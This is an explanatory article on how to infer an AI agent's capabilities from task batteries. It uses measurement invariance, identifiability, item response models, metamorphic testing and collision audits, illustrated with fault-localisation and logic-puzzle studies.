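# Measurement invariance and identifiability when inferring an agent's capabilities from a battery of tasks

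## Background: from task results to claims about capability

An AI agent here is a software system, usually a language model connected to tools, that pursues a goal over several steps. Its capability is what it can do across tasks, including tasks it has never encountered. Evaluators can't observe capability directly, so they infer it from the agent's scores on a set of tasks. This inference depends on two properties of the evaluation. Measurement invariance holds when agents with equal capability have the same distribution of scores, regardless of their group or the test conditions. Identifiability holds when different values of the quantity being inferred imply different observable data, so that enough data could determine its value. Measurement invariance comes from psychometrics, the study of measuring human abilities and traits, and identifiability comes from statistics and econometrics.

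### Two inferences from one score

If an agent passes 43 of 50 programming tasks, the result directly describes only those 50 tasks, but people usually expect the agent to pass about 86% of further tasks from the same source. If the 50 tasks are a random sample from that source, sampling theory gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 93% for the agent's long-run pass rate. With 430 passes in 500, also 86%, the interval narrows to about 83% to 89%.

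Many readers also conclude that the agent is good at programming. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, treats this as a separate and larger inference, because the claim extends to differently worded tasks, other formats and the conditions in which people will use the system. Adding tasks from the same source gives a more precise estimate of performance on that source, but it doesn't help establish how that performance relates to programming in general.

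### What the evaluator records

A task (called an item in psychometrics) is one unit with its own result, and a battery is the set of tasks that an evaluator gives an agent to infer its capabilities. A published battery with a fixed scoring method is usually called a benchmark. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Each run leaves a trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent saw, did and returned. A scorer then turns the run into a score. The scorer may be a suite of tests that the agent's code has to pass, or a second language model that judges an essay. The figure 43 is the number of passes after the scorer has reduced each of 50 traces to a pass or a fail.

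With several agents, the results form a response matrix, with agents as rows and tasks as columns. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of the textbook, lists the dimensions of many such matrices. The matrix for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents resolve real issues from software projects, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each row is a combination of a model and a harness, so any capability estimated from it depends partly on the harness. Matrices can also be incomplete. LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems, has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells are filled because older models were tested only on the earlier problem sets. Comparing the models' raw averages would therefore mean comparing scores on different sets of problems.

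### Item response models

An item response model gives the probability of success on a task from the agent's capability and the task's properties. The simplest is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the agent's capability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. An agent with θ = 1 facing a task with b = 0 succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Its probability of success is 0.50 on a task with b = 1 and 0.27 on one with b = 2. The formula depends only on the difference θ − b, so the evaluator sets the zero of the scale by convention.

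The 86% pass rate measures performance only on this battery, because the capability it implies under the model depends on how difficult the tasks are. It would correspond to a capability of about 1.8 if all 50 tasks had difficulty 0, but about 2.8 if they all had difficulty 1.

Tasks differ in more than difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance of success climbs with capability:

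P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Two agents with θ = 1 and θ = −1 attempt a task with b = 0. If a = 2, their chances of passing are 0.88 and 0.12, so a pass or a fail is strong evidence about which agent produced it. If a = 0.5, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so one result is only weak evidence.

The choice between the two models affects whether a total score is an adequate summary of an agent's results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* proves that under the Rasch model, the number of passes contains all the information in the results about θ, so knowing which tasks the agent passed adds nothing. Under the two-parameter model, which tasks the agent passed also matters, and passes on highly discriminating tasks should count for more. Anyone who ranks agents by average score therefore relies on the Rasch model, even if they don't realize it.

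Both models assume local independence, meaning that success on one task is statistically independent of success on another, given θ and the task parameters. Tasks that share a prompt template or a source text can violate this assumption. Both models also assume that a task's difficulty, b, is fixed, but in a long interactive task, the difficulty of the remaining steps depends on what the agent has already done.

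### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which an evaluation gives consistent scores when repeated. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the intended interpretation of the scores.

An evaluation can be reliable without being valid for the claim it is used to support. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook illustrates this with a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs and which passes every check of internal consistency. But its makers copied the tasks from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top-ranked models are exactly those whose training data included that site. Evaluators call this contamination. The scores are reproducible, but they reflect memory of particular solutions, so they don't establish that the models can code. A good fit to the Rasch model would not have exposed the problem, because models can differ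 along a single, orderly scale of how much they have memorised, and the response matrix will then have the pattern the Rasch formula requires.

The chapter also adopts the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's stricter definition of validity, which requires that the capability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. The contaminated benchmark fails the causal condition. Whether "capability" names a real property of an AI system is disputed.

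### Measurement invariance

The standard definition of measurement invariance appears in Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, where he credits it to Gideon Mellenbergh. Let X be the scores, W the unobserved property that they measure and V the variable that sorts the test-takers into groups. The scores are measurement invariant with respect to V if

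F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v,

where F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a score of x or lower. In words: for anyone who already knows an agent's capability, learning its group adds nothing to the prediction of its scores. Meredith had race, sex and age in mind for V, but he notes that the nature of the variable is immaterial. For AI agents it could be the company that trained the model, the harness, or the language of the prompts.

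Invariance can hold even when groups have different average scores. Suppose agents from developer A pass a task 73% of the time and agents from developer B pass it 50% of the time. The Rasch model gives these rates if the task has difficulty 0 for everyone, A's agents have θ = 1, and B's have θ = 0. Invariance then holds, and the gap is a true difference in capability. But the model gives the same rates if all the agents have θ = 1 and the task has difficulty 0 for A's agents and 1 for B's, perhaps because its instructions follow a format that only A uses in training. In that case invariance fails. The two pass rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, so psychometricians have developed tests that also use results from other tasks.

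Equal average scores at a given capability are not enough for invariance either, because the definition covers the whole distribution of scores. Meredith points out that if scores vary more in one group, equally qualified people have unequal chances of being selected. Similarly, if equally capable agents faced a pass mark well above their expected score, those in the group whose scores vary more would pass more often.

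He also warns that invariance between men and women does not guarantee invariance once each sex is divided by age. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who has shown that a battery works alike for two harnesses has not yet shown that it works alike for different models within each harness.

### Identifiability

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, gave the problem its general form. They define a "structure" as a complete account of how the data arise, with a definite value for every unobserved quantity. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same probability distribution of the observed variables. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every structure equivalent to the true one. Data provide information only about the distribution of the observed variables, so when two equivalent structures give a quantity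 different values, the data cannot help determine which value is correct.

This problem differs from having too little data. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separates the two by asking what would remain unknown even with unlimited observations. In his example, an economist observes only price and quantity in a market. Each observation is the point where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift from one period to the next for reasons the economist cannot see. No number of these points reveals the slope of either line, because other pairs of slopes explain every point equally well. A different kind of observation can help. If rainfall affects the supply of a crop but has no direct effect on demand, adding rainfall to the data makes the slope of demand identifiable, though not the slope of supply. If rainfall turns out not to affect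 supply, neither slope is identifiable.

Suppose the agent that passed 43 of the 50 tasks is run repeatedly, and it passes 40 of them every time and each of the other 10 in 30% of runs, for an average of 43. One explanation is that the agent has never seen any of the tasks, and that 40 are easy for it and 10 are hard. Another is that it memorised solutions to the 40 it always passes during training, and passes unfamiliar tasks of this kind 30% of the time. An evaluator who records only passes and fails on these 50 tasks can't distinguish the two explanations, which makes them observationally equivalent.

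Unlike people, who remember the questions and get tired, a model that keeps no memory between runs can attempt the same task thousands of times. The error in its estimated pass rate shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For one of the harder tasks, 100 runs give a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points and 10,000 runs give about 0.5. But more runs only make the 30% estimate more precise, and they can't solve the identifiability problem because both explanations predict that same 30%. Fifty new tasks with the same mix of difficulty, written after the model's training ended, would quickly distinguish the explanations, since the first predicts about 43 passes and the second about 15. The new tasks serve the same purpose as rainfall does for Koopmans, and they share its weakness. If they are close copies of the old ones, memory still helps the model and the evaluator learns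 little.

An evaluator could also remove the difficulty formally by assuming that no memorisation took place. But Koopmans and Reiersol write that assumptions should rest on prior knowledge of the subject and perhaps on simplicity, never on the wish to make a quantity identifiable.

### Where the two ideas come from

The two ideas developed close together. According to Dufour and Hsiao (2006), Wright and Working were the first economists to raise the identification problem, in papers that go back to 1915. Psychologists encountered it in factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved factors. Godfrey Thomson used numerical examples to show that one such model was not identifiable. Koopmans and Reiersol drew on both fields, and thanked Rasch and the factor analyst L. L. Thurstone for discussions of the subject.

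Measurement invariance came out of arguments over bias in mental testing. Meredith presented his account of it in 1993 as a presidential address to the Psychometric Society, and began with a puzzle in the scores of 86 women and 71 men on 12 cognitive tests. He got a fully satisfactory fit only by letting some tests have sex differences beyond any difference in the underlying abilities, and he found that troubling.

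AI researchers adopted these tools because their data resemble exam results. As *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out, a school examination and an AI benchmark both produce a table of who succeeded at which items, from which somebody infers ability. Researchers also want to cut the cost of testing by asking fewer questions. The paper reports that on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, a test that used an item response model to choose each question reached 95% reliability after about 31 questions.

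The benchmarks themselves are also open to doubt. Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which roughly 22% came with no definition of what they measured. They also report errors in about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and say that removing the faulty items moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from ninth place to second among eleven. That change in rank is somewhat doubtful. The model's reported accuracy rises from 80.9% to 94.6%, but removing 8.8% of the items could raise it to at most 88.7%, even if the model had failed every one of them, so the error rate is the safer figure to rely on.

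Another motive is the practice of giving language models tests made for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Meredith's definition to this practice, with humans and language models as the two groups. A model, they note, can easily look like an average person on a personality questionnaire. Some items are worded in reverse, so a model that always picks the same option scores near the middle of the scale, where human averages often lie. The matching totals are therefore not evidence of a shared trait. If invariance between people and models fails, they argue, then either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, if models have it at all.

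## Stating what the score must ignore and what it must follow

A useful score stays the same under some changes and moves under others, and the evaluator has to decide which changes are which before running the agent. A scorer that gives every run 0.5 satisfies Meredith's definition of measurement invariance exactly. Its scores have the same distribution for every harness, language and developer, but only because they have the same distribution for every agent, including agents that can't do any of the tasks. A score computed with a hash function has the opposite problem. A hash function turns a text into a number and gives an unrelated number if one character changes, so two runs that differ only in a timestamp would get different scores, which would be just as useless for inferring capability.

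In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measure how often a language model acting as a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings of the same instruction. They report that in an earlier version of their benchmark, which they withdrew after review, the correct candidate came first in every pairwise comparison. A judge that always answered "A" therefore looked the same as a perfect one. The rebuilt benchmark presents each pair in both orders, so that judge is now right only half the time. It is still perfectly consistent across wordings, so accuracy has to be measured separately.

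Stanford AIMS Lab gives a simple model that contains both requirements. The score of agent i on task j is

Y = λⱼθᵢ + γⱼNᵢ + zᵢⱼ

where θ is the agent's capability, N is some other property of the agent, such as a preference for the first option in a list, and z is whatever is specific to that agent and task. The weights λ and γ determine how strongly the score depends on capability and on the unwanted property. The constant scorer has λ = γ = 0. If λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 on every task, an agent with θ = 1 and N = 0 has the same expected score as an agent with θ = 0.5 and N = 1. More tasks of the same kind won't separate them, because the unwanted property raises the score on every task. An evaluator can look for a nonzero γ by making changes that should have no effect, and for a λ near zero by making changes that should have one.

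### From metamorphic testing to tests of agents

Software engineers developed this approach, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. It checks a relation between the outputs of several runs instead of a single output. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 still knows that a sine program should return the same value for 1.234 and for π − 1.234. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) follows Chen and colleagues in defining a metamorphic relation as a property of an algorithm that involves at least two inputs and their outputs. The relation can require the outputs to be equal or to differ in a known way.

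CheckList (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) applied both kinds of relation to language models. For example, replacing one person's name with another in a restaurant review should not change the predicted sentiment (an invariance test), and adding a complaint should not make the prediction more positive (a directional test). Contrast sets (Gardner and colleagues, 2020) are groups of nearly identical test items in which a small edit typically changes the correct answer. A model that relies on a surface cue tends to get one item in a group right and another wrong.

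As Zhang and Guo (2026) point out in *AgentDiff*, these methods examine single predictions, whereas an agent can reach the same result through different steps. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore compares end states. Two descriptions of a task form a pair if both should lead to the same end state, such as the same meeting in the calendar, whatever steps the agent takes. A survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), covers both the use of metamorphic testing on language models and the use of language models to carry it out.

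### Writing down the claim

"The agent can debug code" is too vague to test. It leaves open whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model with its harness, whether debugging includes repairing the fault, and whether the agent may run the program. A testable version names the thing measured, the capability and the conditions: "This model can find the faulty line in a short Python program that contains one fault, given the source code and a description of what the program should do, without running the code."

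The claim being tested determines which changes the score must ignore and which it must follow. For each feature of the task or set-up, the evaluator asks whether changing it should change the result if the claim is true. Using a different harness should not change the score if the claim is about the model alone. But if the claim is about the model with a particular harness, replacing the harness produces a different agent, so the score need not stay the same.

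Many changes to a task are irrelevant to the score only under certain conditions. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question should not affect the score unless one option is "all of the above". Changing the file layout of a programming task should not affect it as long as the program can still find its files and the instructions refer to the right places. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires reworded prompts to keep the same task or rubric, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode.

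Renaming a tool is harder to classify. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) includes replacing a tool's name with a readable alias or a partly opaque identifier. If the description still explains what the tool does, the agent has enough information to choose it. Half of the items at RoTBench's "heavy" noise level shuffle the names among the tools, so that each name is attached to a different tool's description. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) notes that this can mislead a model that chooses tools by name. Replacing the names with standard, meaningless labels narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted tool lists for every model. Shuffling therefore adds false information, and an evaluator who lists it as a harmless renaming would penalize the agent for using the information it was given. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that tended to keep calling a tool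 by its old name after a change. That is a failure of invariance if the new name was in the instructions.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its relevance. *AgentPerturb* (2026) analyses 67 changes to the tools of one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description was the smallest type of edit but reduced performance the most, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one reduced it by only about five percentage points. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) groups edits that should be harmless, such as changing the order of usage descriptions, with edits that should cause errors, such as giving a parameter the wrong data type. An evaluator who averaged the effects of all these edits into one robustness score could not interpret the result.

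### An example: finding a fault in a program

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, tested a claim close to the one above on three models. They studied finding faults, not repairing them, because an agent can write a patch that passes the tests without locating the fault precisely. They took short programs that solve LeetCode problems and changed one expression in each. One program computes the largest profit from buying a share and selling it later. It keeps the lowest price so far, `mi`, and updates the best profit with `max(ans, v - mi)`, where `v` is today's price. The fault changes the minus to a plus. Since `mi` starts at infinity, the faulty program returns infinity for any list of prices.

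Three irrelevant and three relevant changes for this claim are:

| Change | Type | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace variable names with single letters | Irrelevant | Accuracy stays the same |
| Add code that has no effect | Irrelevant | Accuracy stays the same |
| Rewrite loops and conditions in an equivalent form | Irrelevant | Accuracy stays the same |
| Put the fault on a different line | Relevant | The agent names the new line |
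| Restore the correct expression | Relevant | The agent reports no fault |
| Withhold the description of what the program should do | Relevant | Accuracy falls |

The evaluator has to check that an irrelevant change preserves the task. Daxerer and colleagues accepted a rewrite only if the correct program still passed all its tests, the faulty program still failed at the same point, and restoring the original expression on the recorded line made the faulty program pass. Of 3,050 rewritten programs, 3,022 met these conditions. The tests included a median of 99 checks per problem and can confirm only the behaviour they cover. The rewrites also moved some faults to other lines, so the researchers had to update the answer key. The score should stay the same under an irrelevant change, even if the correct answer moves from line 5 to line 6.

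Renaming variables and adding dead code changed accuracy by at most one point, and every confidence interval included zero. Restructuring loops and conditions lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 96.1% for the model Luna 6 and from 98.8% to 96.4% for Qwen 3.8. Sol 6.1 stayed at 99.9% across all the rewrites. In about 70% of the new errors, the models blamed a condition that the rewrite had wrapped in a double negation, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. Programmers rarely write conditions like that. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) excludes unnatural rewrites because they can confuse a model in ways that would not arise in practice. The two-point loss is therefore weak evidence that the models have a problem with ordinary code.

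The study covers only some of the relevant changes. It partly covers moving the fault, because each original program yielded up to five faulty versions with different edits. It cannot cover restoring the correct expression, because the prompt told the model that there was one bug and required a line number. A test of this change needs an option to report no fault. Research on security flaws shows why. A model that flags every function as vulnerable is right about every vulnerable version but wrong about every patched one, and *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports that models rarely judge both versions correctly. The study also does not cover withholding the description, which Daxerer and colleagues always supplied. If accuracy barely fell without it, the model might be recognising a familiar LeetCode problem or working out the program's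 purpose from the code.

*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, an earlier study by Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), reported much worse results. After changes that preserved a program's behaviour, models failed in 78% of cases to find a fault they had found before. The models were older and the programs longer, at least 50 lines each. The researchers also selected faults that a model had already found once, so some failures would be expected even without the changes if its answers vary between runs. Some of the edits were also misleading. In one example, the researchers renamed a function that solves a chess puzzle to `howManyQueens` and added a comment that wrongly described another function as counting queens. Such edits are irrelevant to a claim that a model can follow what code does, but they are relevant to a claim that it can work in well-documented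 code, where programmers expect comments to be true.

Haroon and colleagues also placed faults throughout the programs, yet 56% of the faults that models found were in the first quarter of the lines and only 6% were in the last quarter. An evaluator should therefore add the order of functions to the list of irrelevant changes.

### Budgets, language and memory

Whether invariance holds can depend on the conditions stated in the claim, including the token budget. When Daxerer and colleagues told the models to run the program and use a debugger, the small difference in scores between the original and rewritten programs shrank to 0.1 points or less, but the models used 15 to 27 times as many tokens on the rewritten programs.

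If a claim is about what an agent can do with ample resources, the evaluator should raise the time and token limits until scores stop improving. The score should then ignore any further increase. If the claim is about what the agent can do within a limit, the claim should state that limit, and lowering it should lower the score. When comparing judges, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave them all the same limit of 1,024 tokens, because a tighter limit for some models could have cut off their answers before the verdict. Budgets seem to matter more when comparing methods than when comparing models. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), token use explained 5.7% of the variance in scores across reasoning strategies but only 0.8% across models, after accounting for the tasks and the systems.

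The language of a task can be a distraction or part of what the evaluator wants to measure. In a debugging test, a description in Portuguese should give the same result as one in English if the claim covers people who write in either language. If the claim covers only English, the Portuguese result is irrelevant. Stanford AIMS Lab treats language as a possible source of unwanted variance, but also criticises English-only safety tests as too narrow to support a general claim about safety.

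When a long run fills the model's context window, the harness may delete or summarise earlier steps. If the claim is about the model with its harness, this memory management is part of the agent. If the claim is about the model alone, changing the method of summarising is irrelevant only if the new method keeps the information the task requires. An agent whose summary omits the message describing the error it is trying to fix faces a different task.

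### Whether robustness to wording is part of capability

Prompt wording is the most disputed case. Sclar and colleagues (2023) studied small formatting changes, such as casing, spacing and separators. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that formatting alone can change accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual scorer compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options. Under that scorer, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On the mathematics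 benchmark MATH, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as those from a language-model judge.

This is strong evidence against treating every fall in score as a weakness of the model, but stable averages can hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same mark, right or wrong, under all 12 templates, but only 52% did on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. *JudgeSense* found that the judge can be sensitive to wording too, though mostly when rating quality on a scale, which is less definite than comparing an answer with a known solution.

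Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that more capable models are still sensitive to changes in the prompt. Typos, spacing errors and similar edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points and GPT-5's by up to 9.3, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. These figures use the most harmful edit on each benchmark, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases were much less harmful. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, but none of the other seven models lost more than 1.2. The paraphrase results mostly agree with those of Hua and colleagues, and the larger losses come from damaged text. Romanou and colleagues also attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to the prompt. That share is an upper limit, because they ran each prompt once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation.

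Zhang and Guo got nearly the opposite result for agents. Paraphrases and synonyms changed an agent's final answer about 20 points more often than reordering, formatting or irrelevant sentences did. But most of the models they tested were small, and a model with only 3 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases. Although a second small model checked them, some paraphrases may have changed the question. Romanou and colleagues used the much larger GPT-4o, which could explain part of the disagreement.

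Evaluators have good reasons to count robustness as part of the capability. People make typos and phrase requests in their own way, so an agent that needs one exact wording is less useful to them. Sensitivity can also expose memorisation. De Koning and colleagues rewrote faulty Java programs without changing their behaviour, and all seven models they tested then repaired fewer of them. The losses on an older benchmark ranged from 4.1% for GPT-4o to 16% for Llama 3.1, and were larger where the original code was more familiar to the model. An evaluator who dismissed those losses as noise would miss evidence that some of the original successes came from memory.

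The argument against this is that a robustness score and a debugging score measure different things. If an agent finds a fault when the instruction ends in a full stop but misses it when the instruction ends in a colon, it has shown that it can find the fault. Counting the failure against its debugging capability puts the unwanted term N back into the score. There is also no neutral wording that would settle the matter, because any single choice can favour some models. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts on six models and found that, for most pairs of models, the prompts that worked best for one were only weakly related to those that worked best for the other.

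Which score to use depends on the claim being tested. Suppose an agent solves 90% of a set of tasks under one wording, 80% under another and 40% under a third. If the claim is that the agent lacks a dangerous capability, the relevant score is 90%, because someone who wants to misuse the agent can search for the best wording. The evaluator should choose that wording on one set of tasks and measure the agent's score with it on another, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If the claim is that the agent works reliably however people phrase their requests, the 40% is enough to reject it. The average, 70%, suits a claim about typical users only if they use the three wordings equally often.

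## Checking before any run that the battery can settle the claim

Once the evaluator has written down the claim and the changes that the score should follow or ignore, it is possible to check on paper whether the planned observations can settle the claim. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, set out an audit for this that needs no model calls:

1. List the behaviours the agent might have. Each is a complete rule for what the agent would answer in every planned observation.
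2. State the quantity sought and work out its value for each behaviour.
3. List the planned observations.
4. Look for two behaviours that differ in the quantity but give the same answers in every observation.

Luo and colleagues call such a pair a collision. If there is one, the evaluator has to change the plan, because no result could distinguish the two behaviours. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes a similar check, in which a benchmark fails if a system without the target mechanism can pass it. The audit makes the check mechanical, but only for a finite list of behaviours.

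### A worked example

Suppose the claim is that an agent can find the faulty line in a short program. The fault is on line 5, and the agent may also answer "no fault". The relevant edit restores the correct expression, which changes the right answer to "no fault", while the irrelevant edit renames the variables and leaves the right answer as "line 5". The aim is to measure whether the agent's answer correctly reflects whether and where there is a fault, in this program and in others like it.

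| Behaviour | Original task | Relevant edit | Irrelevant edit | Follows the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | line 5 | no fault | line 5 | Yes |
| Never updates | line 5 | line 5 | line 5 | No |
| Reacts to any edit | line 5 | no fault | no fault | No |

An agent might have memorised the faulty program and its answer, in which case any edit to the program would make it report no fault.

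All three behaviours get the original task right, so they are observationally equivalent on it and it cannot help tell them apart. With that task alone there are two collisions, because the agent that updates correctly looks the same as the agent that never updates and the same as the agent that reacts to any edit. The latter two also look the same as each other, but that isn't a collision, since the claim is false of both. Adding the relevant edit separates the agent that never updates from the one that updates correctly, and adding the irrelevant edit does the same for the agent that reacts to any edit. With both edits, no collision remains.

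An incomplete battery can still settle the claim if it produces certain results. Suppose the evaluator runs only the original task and the relevant edit. If the agent still reports line 5 after the repair, the claim is false, but if it reports no fault, the claim could still be true or false. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, distinguish a quantity that is identifiable at one particular observed value from one that is identifiable everywhere. An evaluator who only wants a chance to refute a claim can use fewer observations than one who wants to settle it whatever the results.

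### The theorem behind the audit

Let H be the list of behaviours, O the set of observations, h(o) the answer that behaviour h gives in observation o, and τ(h) the value of the quantity we want to infer. A collision is a pair h and h′ in H with τ(h) ≠ τ(h′) but h(o) = h′(o) for every o in O. The theorem is that the observations identify τ over H if and only if there are no collisions.

If two behaviours form a collision, they produce the same results but have different values of τ. Any method of interpreting the results gives both the same verdict, so the verdict is wrong for at least one of them. If there are no collisions, all behaviours that produce the same results have the same value of τ. The evaluator can therefore list the value for each possible set of results in advance, run the battery and look up the answer.

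This is the finite case of Basse and Bojinov's definition, which also covers the parameters of statistical models. The proof assumes that the agent has one of the listed behaviours and that a behaviour always gives the same answer in the same situation. Real agents can violate both assumptions.

### Seven behaviours and 36 observations

Luo and colleagues' full case uses logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, and the model must label a statement true, false or unknown. A separate program, the solver, computes the right answer. The relevant edit changes the right answer to "unknown", and the irrelevant edit changes the text but not the answer.

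The researchers also vary the answer format. The letters A, B and C can stand for the three options in six orders. Either the model writes a letter, or the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the three options. Three versions of the puzzle, six letter orders and two ways of reading the answer make 36 observations, or cells.

Of the seven behaviours on the list, only the ideal one responds correctly to edits in all 36 cells. The other six are never updating, reacting to any edit, always picking the same letter, updating only under some letter orders, and two versions of succeeding with only one way of reading the answer. There are therefore six possible collisions, one between the ideal behaviour and each of the others.

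| Observations | Cells | Distinguishable classes | Collisions | The ideal behaviour looks the same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, one letter order, one way of reading | 1 | 1 | 6 | All the others |
| Everything | 36 | 7 | 0 | None |
| No relevant edit | 24 | 4 | 3 | Never updates, and two more |
| No irrelevant edit | 24 | 6 | 1 | Reacts to any edit |
| Only one way of reading | 18 | 5 | 1 | Succeeds with only one way of reading |
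| Only one letter order | 6 | 5 | 1 | Updates only under some orders |

With only one letter order, the battery sorts the seven behaviours into five classes. There is only one collision, in which a behaviour that has the property can't be distinguished from one that lacks it. The other behaviours that the battery confuses with each other all lack the property, so confusing them doesn't affect this claim.

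Luo and colleagues list the results for all 16 combinations of the four components. Whatever else is included, adding the relevant edit removes three collisions, and adding any other component removes one. So no component can replace another. For instance, more letter orders will never expose an agent that reacts to any edit.

### The smallest sufficient set

Running 36 versions of every task is slow, particularly for agents whose runs take hours. To find a smaller set, the evaluator considers each pair of behaviours that differ in the quantity sought and lists the cells where their answers differ. A set of cells is sufficient if it includes at least one cell from each list. This is a hitting-set problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. But with six lists and 36 cells it is easy, because a computer can try all 630 pairs of cells.

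Two cells are enough for the seven behaviours. One is too few, because no cell separates the ideal behaviour from more than four of the other six. A written answer to the relevant edit can separate it from four, leaving the agent that reacts to any edit and one of the two that succeed with only one way of reading. A probability-based answer to the irrelevant edit exposes both of those. The search found 26 pairs of cells that work, all of this form. (Luo and colleagues describe the last of these behaviours as failing when the model writes its answer, yet only a probability-based answer exposes it here, so the description seems to be the wrong way round.)

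This saving depends on knowing the wrong behaviours in detail. If an agent updates only under some letter orders, one cell is enough to expose it, provided that cell uses an order under which the agent fails. The list specifies those orders, but nobody knows them in advance for a real model.

A minimal set also gives few chances to discover a behaviour missing from the list. In the debugging example, the two edits have four possible patterns of right and wrong answers. The listed behaviours account for three, so only an agent that gets both edits wrong would show that the list is incomplete. Adding the original task gives eight patterns, five of which match no listed behaviour. It therefore makes sense to find the smallest set first, then spend some of the money it saves on observations that look redundant.

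### When no permitted observation helps

Sometimes a benchmark grades two answers differently even though no permitted observation can distinguish them. In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) found this in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which models run experiments in simulated worlds, predict how objects will move and explain the underlying law. A language model grades the explanation against a rubric. In two of the eleven public worlds, the highest grade requires the model to attribute the force to a "fractional operator" instead of an ordinary power law. But in this simulator they are the same law, so no experiment the model can run will favour one name over the other. A fractional operator with parameter α gives a force proportional to 1/r^(3 − 2α), so α = 0.5 gives exactly an inverse-square force.

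In those two worlds, all 15 results with accurate predictions failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in the worlds where the benchmark's default experiment can settle every graded claim. This is only weak evidence that the collision caused the failures. Eleven of the 15 come from a world whose rubric also describes the force incorrectly, and in a third world all six accurate results failed even though a permitted non-default experiment could have settled the question. But the two laws are mathematically equivalent regardless of these counts, and the benchmark's designers could fix the problem by accepting either name.

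Shetty and Braga-Neto also distinguish cases where a better experiment of the same kind would help from cases that need a different kind of experiment. They checked 62 systems of equations from another benchmark, ODEBench, and found that the initial data were enough to identify the parameters in 60. One of the other two needed only a different starting point. The last was an electrical circuit whose three constants affect its behaviour only through two combinations, so no starting point or length of recording could reveal all three.

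### What two models did

Luo and colleagues then tested versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The first experiment used 24 puzzles, each with six letter orders and two ways of reading the answer, for 576 cases across the two models. The models got the original puzzle right in 232 cases, but they also answered correctly after both edits in only 32 of those, or 13.8% (95% interval 6.8% to 21.8%). They kept their answer after the irrelevant edit 91.8% of the time but changed it correctly after the relevant edit only 16.8% of the time. Neither model responded correctly in all the cells of any puzzle.

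Formatting problems lowered some of these figures. When Llama had to write a letter, 140 of its 144 cases were invalid. The researchers therefore ran further tests that restricted the output to valid options. They also used 48 puzzles in which the relevant edits were split equally among the six possible changes between true, false and unknown. Accuracy on the original puzzles was 0.620 (0.600 to 0.642), but the rate of correct responses to edits was only 0.324 (0.304 to 0.345). On 24 puzzles from a second generator with a different vocabulary, the two rates were 0.646 (0.618 to 0.674) and 0.331 (0.312 to 0.350).

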